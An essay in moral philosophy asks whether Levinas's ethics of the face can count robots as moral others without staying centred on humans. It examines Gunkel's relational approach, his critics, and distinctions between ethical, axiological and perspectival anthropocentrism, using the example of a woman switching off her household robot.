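# Can Levinas's ethics of the other include robots without putting humans back at the centre?

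## Levinas's ethics and what anthropocentrism can mean

Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995) was a French philosopher who held that ethics begins when another person confronts me, before I know what that person is. Moral philosophers have mostly started instead from what a being is and derived from that how people ought to treat it. In a series of books since 2007, David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, has argued that starting from the encounter, as Levinas does, lets a robot count as an "other" without resembling a human being. His critics answer that human reactions then settle everything, so ethics stays as centred on humans as before.

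They disagree about quite ordinary cases like this one. A woman has owned a household robot for three years. It carries the laundry, reminds her about her pills and answers when she talks to it. A newer model arrives tomorrow, so she goes to switch the old one off for good. As she reaches for the switch, the robot turns its head towards her and she takes her hand away, even though she knows that a motor turned the head because a camera registered movement. Does she owe the robot anything, or does she only feel that she does? If she owes it something only because a human happened to respond in a certain way, is ethics still centred on humans?

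### Moral standing and the properties approach

A being has moral standing if others owe it consideration for its own sake. Philosophers call such a being a "moral patient" and distinguish the term from "moral agent", a being that has duties. A newborn child, for example, is a patient but not an agent. Sætra (2021) draws this distinction in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*.

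The words "for its own sake" matter here. Immanuel Kant suggested in his lectures on ethics that cruelty to a dog might harden a person's character and make them crueller to humans. A survey of the field, *environmental ethics*, uses this argument as its example of a purely instrumental wrong. On Kant's account, the dog's owner owes his duty concerning the dog to other people. The woman with the robot could be in the same position. Perhaps someone who throws out a companion of three years without a thought grows careless with her friends. That would be a good reason to hesitate, but it would not give the robot moral standing.

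How would anyone find out whether it has? Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, describe the usual procedure, which Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, had earlier named the properties approach. It has three lines:

1. Having property P is enough for moral standing.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. So entity E has moral standing.

The usual candidates for P are sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain), consciousness, rationality and membership of the human species. If P is sentience, the robot's standing depends on whether it feels anything. If it feels nothing, this argument gives it no standing, and the woman's hesitation is not evidence that it has any.

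The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects it must dispute a premise. One doubt concerns the choice of property, since philosophers have at various times proposed reason, a soul, life and sentience, and have never agreed. Every candidate also produces awkward cases. Sætra asks what a criterion of reason implies for animals that have more of it than some humans do. Any threshold low enough to include infants also includes dogs and many other animals. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add the worry that humans have always chosen the property, and their choices have put humans at the top.

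The other doubt is whether people could detect feelings in a robot. They cannot observe feelings from outside, so they infer them from behaviour and, with animals, from a nervous system like their own. A robot has no such nervous system, and its behaviour is weak evidence because engineers can build it in directly. Sætra notes that some robots already model emotions and homeostasis, the self-regulation that keeps a living body going.

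These difficulties are real, but they don't refute the approach. Both concern what people can know (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh themselves call them epistemological), and a kicked dog suffers whether or not anyone can prove it. The approach also has an answer to the problem of detection. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh report that the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that a high probability of sentience might be enough to give an AI system moral status. The choice of property is a harder problem, because no measurement could settle which property matters. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh conclude that it is a mistake to start from properties, and they propose a relational approach, on which moral standing arises in relations and encounters. Gunkel's version comes largely from Levinas.

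### The same, the other and the face

Levinas set out his position in *Totality and Infinity* (1961). He uses phenomenology, the practice, founded by Edmund Husserl, of describing experience as someone lives through it, before applying any theory. He begins by describing enjoyment. Cook (2022), in *The More-Than-Human Other of Levinas's Totality & Infinity*, reconstructs this description with an example from another commentator, James Mensch, in which someone bites into a fresh peach. During the bite, she experiences taste, juice and her hunger going away, rather than a separate object with a front and a back. No one else can do the eating for her, and the peach, which was other than her, becomes part of her.

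Levinas calls this "the transmutation of the other into the same". "The same" is his word for the self together with everything it has absorbed into its own understanding and use. Understanding a thing absorbs it, as eating does, because bringing it under a concept one already has is also a way of making it one's own. Levinas thought that European philosophers, including Kant, Hegel and Heidegger, had treated other people this way by giving each person a place in a system of thought. The "totality" of his title is such a system.

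For Levinas, the other is whoever confronts me and resists being reduced to my concepts, my needs or my picture of myself. He calls this otherness alterity. Reducing the other destroys it, even when I have the best intentions. I have already lost it if I see someone as a second version of myself, with the same hopes and reasons in a different body.

The resistance does not depend on strength. Although one person can overpower, lock up or kill another, Levinas describes the infinity of the other as "stronger than murder". Cook explains that the killer removes the other's appearance from the world, but the challenge to the killer remains unchanged.

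Levinas uses "the face" to mean the way the other addresses and obliges me, not the other's visible features. The other does appear with features, as one picture among others in the world, but at the same moment breaks through that picture. In the essay "Meaning and Sense", Levinas compares this to someone opening a window on which his own image was already forming. Whatever a portrait painter could copy belongs to the image. The face is the demand, which Levinas puts into words as "you shall not commit murder" and calls the first word. A moulded plastic head with cameras for eyes has features, but the definition alone does not decide whether it has a face.

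Levinas uses "ethics" to name this interruption, in which the presence of the other calls the same into question. Cook distinguishes it from what Levinas calls morality, which is any code of conduct, including utilitarian and deontological ones. Ethics in Levinas's sense is the bare fact that one ought to be good, and codes come afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, his philosophy is not an ethics if that word means making rational laws for oneself, calculating happiness or cultivating virtues. So *Totality and Infinity* offers no list of duties, no test for who is an other, and no procedure for the woman at the switch to follow.

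### Ethics before ontology

Ontology is the study of what there is and of what things are. Levinas called ethics "first philosophy", a title Aristotle had given to metaphysics. One fairly modest part of what he meant is that, in the encounter, the demand reaches me before I have worked out who is making it. For example, someone who hears a cry on the stairs starts to get up before she asks herself whose voice it was.

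He also meant, more ambitiously, that knowledge itself depends on ethics. In Cook's reconstruction, the argument starts from the privacy of enjoyment. Alone, the woman with the peach could not distinguish what holds for her from what holds for everybody. She learns to do so by speaking with others, since telling someone that the peach is ripe places it in a world they share and, in a way, offers it to them. Levinas even defines objectivity by this gift. But a contented eater has no reason to offer anything. The prompting must come from another whose need disturbs her contentment, and it is ethical before it is rational. Every theory about what beings are, including the properties approach, would then rest on a prior obligation.

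Much depends on Levinas's description of enjoyment as closed in on itself. A reader who thinks that a burnt hand already teaches a solitary person the difference between how things seem and how they are will not accept what Levinas builds on that description. The modest claim does not need the ambitious one, and the modest claim is the one that fits the woman and her robot, since she took her hand off the switch before she had any theory of the matter. But a response can come before theory without being warranted, as when people jump at rubber snakes. Levinas would say that asking for a warrant, in the form of proof about what the other really is, puts ontology first again. Much of the quarrel over robots is about whether that reply is good enough.

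### Asymmetry and the third party

Levinas describes the ethical relation in the first person because it makes sense only "starting from an I", a phrase from *Totality and Infinity* quoted in TheCollector's *Facing the Other*. An onlooker sees two equals with the same claim on each other, but the person who hears the other's demand cannot take that outside view. She finds that she owes the other more than she can give, and she cannot wait for the other to reciprocate first. The relation is asymmetric because I owe the other more than I may demand in return. Levinas repeated the point in *Ethics and Infinity* (1982), a book of radio conversations with Philippe Nemo. In the passage Philopedia quotes, he says that reciprocity is the other's own affair.

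Levinas's account of obligation is unusual because it does not require the other to be able to reciprocate. For a contract theorist such as Thomas Hobbes, obligations come from terms that reasonable parties would accept, and each party must be able to keep its side of the contract.

In *Otherwise than Being* (1974), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as his second great work, Levinas wrote less about otherness than before and more about the neighbour and proximity. He described the self as a hostage, responsible for others before it has chosen or promised anything. Discussing only two people hides the problem that there are always others, and Levinas treats this problem most fully in this book.

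The third party is another person whose claim competes with the first person's. Suppose a nurse owes everything to the patient in front of her. A second patient arrives, to whom she also owes everything, but the ward has only one free bed. Giving everything to one patient would wrong the other. She has to compare two people whom Levinas considers incomparable, so she needs to know how ill each of them is and who can wait. Such comparisons require knowledge, rules, courts and equal treatment, which Levinas groups under justice. The nurse can now ask for fair treatment too, as one person among the others. Levinas therefore accepts that ontology has a proper role, and objects only when someone puts it before ethics.

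Levinas took the other to be a human being, though his scattered remarks on animals and things may leave room for a broader reading. Cook, who favours a broader category, reports that the overwhelming majority of commentators also read Levinas as limiting the other to humans.

### Three kinds of anthropocentrism

Critics usually object that that restriction is anthropocentric, but those who try to lift it face the same objection. The word can be used both ways because it has no settled meaning. Droz (2022), in *Anthropocentrism as the scapegoat of the environmental crisis*, reviewed 351 articles and books in five languages and found that writers who use it as a reproach mostly leave it undefined. She asks them who places what at the centre of what. Mylius, in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, lists ten definitions from environmental philosophy and objects that they make anthropocentrism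 look like a matter of human superiority, when a way of thinking can revolve around humans without ranking them above anything.

It helps to separate three questions in the dispute about robots: who can count morally, whose values are used to judge this, and from whose standpoint someone makes the judgement.

Ethical anthropocentrism is a view about who has moral standing. In the strict version only humans have it, while in looser versions some other beings have a little. Sætra takes this term and the next one from *Environmental Ethics for the Long Term* (2014), by the environmental philosopher John Nolt, and goes on to argue that the relational approach is itself anthropocentric. Sætra's example of ethical anthropocentrism in robotics is Joanna Bryson's 2010 argument that robots should be slaves, useful to people but without any worth of their own.

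Axiological anthropocentrism is the view that value comes from humans, whose needs, values or perceptions determine what things are worth. Sætra summarises it as "For us, by us". He stresses that it allows a far larger moral community than ethical anthropocentrism does, since people can find value in almost anything.

A person can hold either view without the other. In the account that Sætra takes from Nolt, philosophers of late antiquity saw the world as a hierarchy in which water serves plants, plants serve animals and animals serve humans, and in which God had given each thing its value. Someone who believes this and also thinks that only humans matter for their own sake is an ethical anthropocentrist, but locates the source of value in God rather than in humanity. Someone who grants moral standing to dogs, rivers and robots because people care about them locates the source of value in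 humanity, but is not an ethical anthropocentrist.

The definition of axiological anthropocentrism is rather loose. It covers valuing a marsh because it holds back floods, which meets a human need, but the word "perceptions" seems to also cover valuing the marsh with no use in mind, which is a different attitude. This looseness shows in how Sætra treats sentience. In one passage he says that an ethics which singles out sentience might be axiologically anthropocentric, and in another he classes the same kind of ethics as axiologically non-anthropocentric. Both can be right, depending on why sentience counts. Human values set the standard if sentience counts because humans happen to prize it, but not if it counts because pain is bad for whoever is in pain.

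Perspectival anthropocentrism is the claim that humans can judge value only from a human standpoint, whatever they judge to be valuable. In a passage that Droz quotes, the philosopher Frederick Ferré wrote in 1994, "We have no choice but to think as humans," and added that people can still cultivate concern for other centres of intrinsic value. Droz regards this kind of anthropocentrism as an unavoidable fact with no normative force, so it is pointless to tell anyone to overcome it. Morito (1995), in *Value, Metaphysics and Anthropocentrism*, similarly treats anthropocentrism as a limiting condition and a necessary starting point, and denies that it is chiefly where values come from.

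Some writers go beyond that modest version. Attfield (2011), in *Beyond Anthropocentrism*, describes writers who defend the human perspective as the inevitable method of any environmental ethics, and also a view that makes human good, conceived broadly enough, the basis of ethics. This last view is about whose good sets the measure, not about standpoint, so someone could accept everything Ferré says about thinking as a human and still reject it.

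A case without robots shows how the questions differ. Suppose a government forbids logging in an old forest because people find the forest beautiful. If the ministers mean that visitors would lose something precious, only the visitors have standing, and the duty concerns the forest in the way that Kant's concerned the dog. Ethical anthropocentrism is consistent with this law. But the ministers might instead mean that something so beautiful deserves protection for its own sake, much as people will save a great painting that nobody plans to visit. Then the forest itself has standing, and ethical anthropocentrism is false.

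On either reading, the forest matters according to human values if its beauty consists in how it looks to people. Suppose that in fifty years people find old forests gloomy and prefer open hillsides. The reason for the law would then be gone, even though the forest itself had not changed. This dependence on human taste makes the law axiologically anthropocentric. A biologist who wants the logging stopped because it would be bad for the beetles in the dead wood would still have that reason after tastes changed.

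The standpoint is human in every version. The ministers judge as humans, and so does the biologist, who knows only what humans can find out about the good of beetles and has to persuade other humans of it. Perspectival anthropocentrism is true of all of them, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. A critic who accuses any of them of something they could have avoided must mean one of the other two kinds of anthropocentrism.

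## Gunkel's case that a robot can be the other

In 2018, in his article *The Other Question* and his book *Robot Rights*, Gunkel distinguished whether robots can have rights from whether they should. The first question is about what robots are or might become, and the second is about how people ought to treat them. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to both. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume warned that statements about what is the case never imply, on their own, a statement about what ought to be. Gunkel thinks most writers on robots have ignored this warning.

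His argument in the two works runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a robot can have rights is a question about its nature, and whether it should have them is a question about conduct. An answer to one does not supply an answer to the other.
2. Combining the two questions produces four positions. On each of them humans decide beforehand, by their own measure, whether robots count.
3. Encounters do not wait for that decision. A person has to respond to whatever confronts her before she knows what it is, and she settles what it is afterwards.
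4. Levinas describes ethics in this order. The other's claim on me comes before my knowledge of the other.
5. Levinas himself accepted only humans as others. But to accept only humans, I must know what someone is before I respond, and his own account forbids me to make my response wait for that.
6. So nobody may rule out in advance that a robot is an other.

### Four positions on robot rights

Two of the four positions have well-known defenders in Bryson, who wants robots to remain servants, and Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on law and on how people behave around robots.

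| Position | Usual reason | Gunkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Robots cannot have rights, so they should not | A robot is a tool | "Tool" is too crude a word for machines that act by themselves and keep people company |
| Robots can have rights, so they should | A robot with the right properties would qualify | This puts the question off to some future robot and derives an "ought" from an "is" |
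| Robots can have rights, but they should not | Bryson: people should build robots to serve | This keeps a class of slaves, and owning slaves harms the owners too |
| Robots cannot have rights, but they should | Darling: people bond with robots, and cruelty coarsens people | This protects robots for the sake of humans |

Gunkel draws on Karl Marx to object to calling robots tools. Marx distinguished a tool, which a worker wields, from a machine, which takes the worker's place and wields the tools itself. A household robot that fetches the laundry unasked is a machine in this sense, but so is a dishwasher, and few people think they have obligations to a dishwasher. Marx's distinction shows that "it's only a tool" is a bad reason for denying robots rights, but there may be better ones.

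People who think that robots can have rights usually have in mind a future robot that is conscious or can suffer. Gunkel (2013), in *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, doubts that anyone could ever show that such a robot exists. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who concluded that nobody can build a computer that feels pain. Dennett's reason was that engineers have no true theory of pain to implement, not that computers are too limited. Gunkel also cites the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who point out that proving a robot can suffer would require building one that does. If robots that can suffer have rights, building one might itself be wrong.

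### Darling's proposal and the mirror

Darling looks like an ally of Gunkel's, since she also wants to protect robots without first proving that they feel anything. She proposes that the law protect social robots, which engineers design to engage people emotionally, much as it protects animals from cruelty. Her first reason is that people see life and feeling in such machines even when they know better, and will refuse to smash a toy dinosaur that whimpers. Her second is that Kant's argument against cruelty to dogs also applies to robots.

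Gunkel credits her with keeping "should" apart from "can". One of his objections is that she bases protection on feelings, which vary from person to person and which designers can manipulate. If protection depends on affection, a robot with large eyes would be protected and a plain steel one that does the same work would not. Manufacturers would then have considerable influence over which machines the law protects.

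In *Robot Rights*, under the heading "It's Really All About Us", Gunkel makes the complaint that matters more for the dispute about anthropocentrism. He objects that Darling's first reason for sparing a robot and the Kantian reason both leave out the other. Suppose the woman at the switch acts on Darling's first reason. She takes her hand away because the robot's turned head means to her what it would mean if she had turned her own. She has then spared a reflection of herself, and has met only what Levinas calls the same. If she acts on the Kantian reason, she spares the robot so as not to become a harder person, and so uses it to look after her own character.

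The Kantian half of this complaint is more damaging than the half about likeness. Someone may begin to care about a seal pup because it looks like a baby, then come to care about the seal for its own sake. So even if people see themselves in robots, it does not follow that they must be protecting robots for human benefit. The Kantian reason does make protection a matter of human benefit, as it did for the dog, and it leaves ethical anthropocentrism in place.

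Darling could accept all this. She is proposing a law, and legislators protect many things, such as statues and historic buildings, without supposing that they owe those things anything. Gunkel allows that her reasons might be useful for getting protections passed, but he objects that none of them concerns the robot itself.

Gunkel and Darling both begin with how people react when faced with a robot. Darling treats the reaction as a fact about human psychology that lawmakers should take into account, while Gunkel treats it as an answer to a claim that comes from outside the person. His critics doubt that he can maintain this difference when the thing outside the person is a camera and a motor.

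### Responding first

Gunkel mentions Simroid, a robot for training dentists that cries out when a student does something that would hurt a patient. Suppose a student's drill slips. On the properties approach, she may carry on if she has no reason to think that Simroid feels pain. But in practice she pulls the drill back before she thinks that Simroid is only a robot.

Gunkel thinks that people generally decide who counts morally in their dealings with others, and then "find" the properties that justify the decision. He and Coeckelbergh make this claim in their 2025 chapter, where they borrow the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek's description of such properties as things that people posit retroactively. One of their examples is industrial farming, which defines animals as raw material. A family that takes in a dog soon discovers that it has a personality, but a company that needs pork does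 not discover one in a pig.

Much of this is plausible as psychology. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, agrees that people don't usually establish which mental properties someone has before deciding how to treat them. But he denies that this makes those properties any less relevant to how someone should be treated. Slave owners also decided how to treat their slaves first, and attributed a lack of reason to them afterwards. The order in which people thought is not enough to show that the slave owners were wrong and the student with the drill was not.

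Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to get rid of properties, only to change their role. They also appeal to Kant's doctrine that people know things only as they appear, never as they are in themselves. On this view, whatever someone takes a robot to be in itself is something she projected onto it after the fact. That goes too far, because appearances can correct one another. If the student opens Simroid's jaw and finds a loudspeaker, she has still observed only appearances, but she now knows more about the cry than she did when she heard it.

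Levinas gives Gunkel a reason that the psychology cannot give for thinking the first response is more than a reflex. On Gunkel's reading, Levinas makes the privacy of other minds the condition of ethics, whereas philosophers usually treat it as an obstacle that moral reasoning has to get past. The other exceeds whatever I can know about him, so I can't look inside him to verify the obligation first. If that is true of people, our inability to check inner lives can't count against robots alone.

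### Turning Levinas against Levinas

Levinas did not draw that conclusion. His other is, in Gunkel's phrase, "still and unapologetically human". So Gunkel proposes to take Levinas's ethics further than Levinas did. He calls this "agreeing with him against himself", a phrase the French philosopher Jacques Derrida used to describe Georges Bataille's reading of Hegel. Gunkel draws on two writers to do this.

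The American literary theorist Jeffrey Nealon had made this complaint in *Alterity Politics* (1998). Nealon argues that Levinas accuses philosophers of absorbing the other into the same, yet describes our response to the other entirely in terms of the human face and voice. This leaves in place what may be the oldest privilege of the same, the belief that only humans have *logos*, the Greek word for both speech and reason. On this view, animals and machines lack *logos*, so they cannot address anyone or place anyone under an obligation.

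Nealon's complaint needs a small correction because of one passage by Levinas, but it still holds. In "Peace and Proximity", a 1984 essay that appears in English in *Alterity and Transcendence* (1999), Levinas writes that the face "is not exclusively the face of man". He means that a human back can oblige me as much as a human face, though the sentence taken alone seems to include animals and perhaps robots. His example is a scene from Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate*, in which relatives of political prisoners queue at the Lubianka in Moscow and a woman reads the misery in the backs of the people ahead of her. The appeal can therefore come from a part of the body that has no features and makes no sound, but in Levinas's example the body is still human.

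Matthew Calarco, an American philosopher who writes about animals, supplies the positive argument in *Zoographies* (2008). He concedes that Levinas was dogmatically anthropocentric, but argues that this is inconsistent with the logic of Levinas's thought. If the other obliges me before I know what the other is, I do not know where the face begins and ends, so I must proceed on the possibility that "anything might take on a face" and keep this possibility permanently open. Calarco calls the result an agnostic form of moral consideration, with "no a priori constraints or boundaries".

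Calarco's inference from ignorance is open to doubt, because a person can be unsure where the face ends and still be completely certain that some things lie beyond it. A walker who cannot say where the foothills end and the mountain begins still knows that the beach is not on the mountain. To reach "anything", Calarco needs the stronger premise that no exclusion is ever safe. He has some historical support for it. Descartes set out to doubt everything he could but, as Derrida remarks, never doubted that animals were automata, and that exclusion now looks like one of his worst mistakes. This is a good reason to reconsider a confident exclusion when something calls it into question, but a weaker reason to treat every exclusion as permanently unsettled.

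Calarco expects readers to find his conclusion absurd because it implies that insects, dirt, hair and fingernails could have a claim on us. He embraces the supposed absurdity, saying that every attempt to widen moral concern has seemed absurd by the standards of common sense. Gunkel gives the example of Thomas Taylor, who published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* in 1792 to ridicule Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of woman. Taylor meant animal rights as a joke, but many philosophers now defend them seriously. Still, plenty of ideas that people once laughed at were wrong, so ridicule is not evidence that fingernails have a claim on us.

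### What openness asks

By writing "might", Calarco asks people not to decide in advance, from what a thing is, that it could never address them. He does not claim that everything has a face, or that every machine has rights. On this view, the woman must not dismiss her hesitation on the grounds that the robot is just a machine and machines don't count. She may still switch it off, perhaps because nothing addresses her when she attends to it, or because she decides that someone else's need comes first.

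This demands much less than a bill of rights for robots would, and Gunkel intends it to be different in kind. Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* describes him as wanting to interrupt the inference from resembling humans to being a person, and from being a person to having rights. Under that inference, a robot would have to become a second version of us before anyone owed it anything.

People give up little by being open in this way. The computer scientist Kate Devlin's review, *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, quotes with approval Gunkel's remark that debating the rights of robots need not take anything away from human beings. That is true of debating, but accepting a robot's claim would take something away, because people cannot meet every claim they are open to. The robot would be a third party, and the nurse with one free bed would have one more patient to compare with the others.

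Gunkel replaces the question of which properties a robot must have with the question of what it takes for something to appear as an other. He deliberately leaves the new question open because he thinks a fixed answer would be one more criterion imposed in advance by those who already count morally. He draws here on the environmental philosopher Thomas Birch, who held that setting any criterion for moral consideration is an act of power over those who have to meet it. But without criteria, two people who disagree about whether a robot has addressed them have no agreed way to settle the matter.

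### How Gunkel's position has changed

Gunkel has not always thought that Levinas's ethics could include robots. In *The Machine Question* (2012), the first book of a trilogy, he argued that philosophers who draw a line between "us" and "them" treat whatever falls outside it as a machine, as Descartes did with animals. On this view, "machine" is a name for exclusion itself more than for any one excluded group, so the machine is an especially hard case for anyone who hopes to include everybody.

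In the 2013 essay, a condensed version of the book's argument, Gunkel concludes that every approach he covers fails. One is Luciano Floridi's information ethics, which gives some moral worth to anything that exists as a coherent body of information. Floridi's theory covers machines, but Gunkel objects that it includes them by finding what they have in common with everything else, and so turns the other into more of the same. Levinas avoids that mistake but excludes machines. Calarco widens the range of others that Levinas recognises, but according to Gunkel he excludes machines too, because his list of things that might have a moral claim contains nothing artificial.

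Gunkel repeats this verdict on Calarco in *The Symptom of Ethics* (2022), but it is unfair. Calarco attributes the list to an imagined, incredulous reader, and in the passage Gunkel quotes it ends with "and so on". Gunkel omits those words when he repeats the list in his own sentence. A few natural examples do not amount to a rule against artefacts, especially since Calarco says that anything might take on a face. Gunkel read Calarco better in 2018, when he applied Calarco's sentence to robots, than he did in 2013 or 2022.

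The later essay gives a more serious reason for pessimism. Gunkel takes over Žižek's idea of a symptom, a part that a system must exclude to be the system it is. He argues that the machine is the symptom of ethics. Moral philosophers exclude it, although much of what they call ethics is itself machine-like. The Ten Commandments, Kant's practical laws and Jeremy Bentham's calculations of happiness are all sets of instructions for producing correct conduct. (Levinas similarly says in "Peace and Proximity" that people may not simply bring cases under a general rule, as a computer can.) Gunkel concludes that every attempt to include everyone creates a new outsider, and that philosophers should study the exclusions instead of trying to design a theory without any.

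If Gunkel is right about that, the 2018 argument faces a problem, since opening the category of the other to robots would only exclude something else. But he supports the general claim partly with a play on words. Asked what Floridi's theory excludes, since it covers everything that exists, he answers "nothing", and he treats this nothing as an excluded party. In the ordinary sense of the words, a theory that excludes nothing has no outsiders. It is also hard to see whom a policy of openness would exclude, since it involves no list of members.

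*Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), the last book of the trilogy, turns from ethics to the categories of law and metaphysics. According to Safdari's (2023) review, *Person, thing, Robot*, Gunkel first argues that nobody has a compelling reason to classify robots as persons, things or a mixture of the two, and then looks for a different order of concepts. Safdari observes that Gunkel's reliance on Levinas is especially noticeable in this second step. So Gunkel's pessimism of 2022 did not last, or at least did not stop him from building on Levinas a year later.

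In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also say that the roles robots play in human society can and should determine their moral and legal standing, a view they attribute to Gunkel's books of 2018 and 2023. This fits badly with Levinas, because a role is a place in a system, and no place in a system captures Levinas's other. In "Peace and Proximity" he warns that peace turns to hatred when people know each other only as members of a class or kind.

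The two ideas give different answers about the woman's robot. Its role was to carry laundry and keep her company, and a newer model will take over that role tomorrow. If roles determine standing, the old robot loses its standing when it is replaced, and she can then switch it off with a clear conscience. If the other obliges her regardless of its role, any obligation she felt when the robot turned its head remains after the replacement arrives. Perhaps Gunkel wants to use roles for law, which needs stable categories, and the encounter for ethics. That would be reasonable, but he and Coeckelbergh discuss moral and legal standing together.

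### Levinas and the word "rights"

Gunkel presents Levinas's ethics as lying beyond rights. In 2018 he supported this by claiming that the word "rights" does not appear in Levinas's published work, which is false. *Alterity and Transcendence* alone contains a 1989 essay called "The Rights of the Other Man" and a 1984 essay with "The Rights of Man" in its title. Levinas opens another essay, *The Rights of Man and the Rights of the Other* (reprinted in 2016), by calling these rights more legitimate than any legislation. López (2010), in *Derechos humanos como derechos del otro en Lévinas*, describes human rights as a constant concern of Levinas's life and thought.

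In the 1989 essay, Levinas also makes an argument that bears on Gunkel's. He begins from the usual modern idea that human rights protect each person's free will. But if each person presses his own freedom, their rights lead to a war of all against all. Kant's solution is that a rational will limits itself by laws that everyone could share, and stays free because it consents to them. Levinas doubts that free will is so fully rational. Even a law I have accepted can be hard on me, and he asks what could move me to give up some of my freedom for my neighbour's. His answer is goodness, an attachment to the other that puts the other first. He concludes that human rights are originally the rights of the other person, before they are mine.

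In *Simone Weil and Emmanuel Levinas on Human Rights*, Delhom describes these as rights of others that come to me as an obligation. They are not rights that I claim for myself. Gunkel is therefore correct that Levinas does not reason as most theorists of rights do, although he is mistaken about the word "rights".

The essays might even have helped Gunkel more than the silence he thought he had found in Levinas. Birch objected that to grant rights to others, someone must already hold the power to grant them. This objection does not apply to the rights Levinas describes, because nobody grants them. In "Peace and Proximity" Levinas finds in the other's exposure "a right older than any conferring of honor and any merit". A right that does not depend on merit does not depend on intelligence or usefulness either, and a robot would need a right of this sort. But Levinas attaches these rights to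 "every human person" and derives them from human nature, so a robot could have them only if Gunkel and Calarco are right that Levinas had no good reason to stop at humans.

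## The case that a machine has no face

Levinas gave reasons for limiting his ethics to human beings, though they are scattered. The best of them concern what it takes for anyone to ask something of someone, and do not depend on ranking humans above everything else.

### Things, a dog and a snake

In *Totality and Infinity*, things have two roles. People live from them, as with the peach, and can give them away. Levinas says people also live from the solid ground, the blue of the sky and the breath of the wind. The household robot fits both roles. The woman lives from it, since it provides her with clean laundry, and she could give it to a neighbour who has broken her hip. Levinas reserves a third role, asking, for the other. In "Meaning and Sense", quoted by Cook, he contrasts the "plastic and mute form" of a phenomenon with the appearance of a face, which "is alive". But none of his examples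 of things turns its head when someone reaches for it, so these passages don't show that a robot belongs with the ground and the wind.

Levinas was less sure about animals. In "The Name of a Dog, or Natural Rights", an essay in *Difficult Freedom*, Levinas (1997) recalls being a Jewish prisoner of war in Nazi Germany, in a forestry unit of seventy men. Their French uniforms protected them from the worst violence, but the free people who passed them, even those who smiled, "stripped us of our human skin". For a few weeks, until the guards chased him away, a stray dog the men called Bobby met them at morning assembly and after work, jumping and barking with delight. "For him, there was no doubt that we were men," Levinas writes. He calls Bobby "the last Kantian in Nazi Germany", but adds that the dog lacked the brain to universalise maxims, that is, to ask, as Kant required, whether everyone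 could act on the same rule.

Cook reports that John Llewelyn takes that remark to exclude Bobby from moral consideration, as Kant would have done, while Diane Perpich takes it to mean that reason may not be what makes anyone ethical. Perpich's reading fits the scene better, because the passers-by could reason but only the dog recognised the men. Neither reading, however, establishes what the men owed Bobby, since in this story he is the one who responds.

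Levinas comes closer to that question earlier in the essay, where he discusses a verse of Exodus that tells the Israelites to throw the dogs meat torn by wild animals. Following the rabbis of the Talmud, he reads the dog as a literal dog and connects the verse with the dogs that did not growl on the night Israel left Egypt. He writes that the meat is the dog's right and a reminder of a debt that stays open. He exclaims, "There is a transcendence in the animal!" Then he wonders whether this interpretation has got lost in rhetoric.

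In "The Paradox of Morality", a 1986 interview with Ainley, Hughes and Wright, Levinas said that ethics extends to all living beings, and he would not entirely deny a dog a face. But he held that the human face comes first and that people discover the animal's face only afterwards. "I don't know if a snake has a face," he said, and he admitted that he could not say at what point something can be called a "face". He was unsure where to draw the line among living things, and machines were not among the cases he was unsure about.

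### Speech

Commentators have tried to supply the missing test for what has a face. According to Cook, Llewelyn and Derrida find that language decides the matter for Levinas, while James Mensch says speech does. Peter Atterton once proposed the ability to feel pain and organs for expressing it, and Christian Diehm proposes having an existence of one's own to pursue. Cook objects that they all make the face the effect of some property, and Gunkel has the same complaint. Whether it is fair depends on the proposal.

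Levinas writes that a being who speaks "comes to assistance of himself". For example, someone who sat for a portrait can object when a visitor misjudges their character, which the portrait cannot do. In a 2016 reply to the philosopher Michal Piekarski, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel refuse to treat speech as a property that sets humans apart. They focus instead on people's power to name, which brings some animals closer and pushes others away. The prisoners used this power when they named Bobby.

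If speech means producing suitable sentences, it is a property, and it doesn't exclude machines. When the woman misunderstands her robot, it can tell her that it meant the other pills. If speech means addressing someone, Levinas can appeal to it without covertly relying on a property, because being addressed is what he set out to describe. But then anyone who uses speech to exclude the robot must first show that it addresses no one.

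The camp story supports Gunkel less than it first seems to. Levinas says the prisoners had become "beings without language", although they talked all day, because the people outside heard their words as "monkey talk". This suggests that whether someone counts as speaking depends on who is listening. But Levinas also mentions a "small inner murmur" that reminded the prisoners of what they were. The people outside wronged the prisoners because there was someone there whom they refused to hear. When people ignore a robot's voice, it is much less clear that they are refusing to hear anyone.

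### Mortality

Levinas also connects the face with death. In the passage that appears in My Jewish Learning's *Responsibility in the Face of the Other*, he describes the face as "the other before death", who asks me not to let him die alone. In *Totality and Infinity*, the other appeals to me through his destitution, nakedness and hunger.

A robot can run down, rust or break. But a technician could copy the old robot's memory into the new model tomorrow, then repair the old body next year and run both, so it is hard to say what would have died in the meantime. If nothing would have, "you shall not kill" does not apply to the robot, however sad the woman is to see it replaced.

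Levinas says that the face makes a demand that makes sense only if the one making it can die. This is a good answer to Gunkel, who would call mortality one more property that humans have chosen, because it makes mortality a condition of the demand rather than a qualification for having a face. Similarly, a promise needs someone who can hold the speaker to it, so nobody can make a promise to a stone, and saying so doesn't rank people above stones. A mortal creature that never speaks could still make the demand, so on this account dogs, and perhaps snakes, have a better claim to a face than a fluent machine does.

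The answer also exposes a gap in Gunkel's reasoning. He argues that anyone who accepts only humans as others must know what someone is before responding. But a person can respond first and find out later. A climber sees a figure clinging to a ledge and throws a rope, then discovers that the figure is a coat caught on a rock. She was right to throw the rope, and she owes the coat nothing. She responded before she knew what the figure was, which is the order Levinas describes. The woman with the robot can likewise take her hand off the switch, learn what the turn of the head amounted to, and then switch the robot off.

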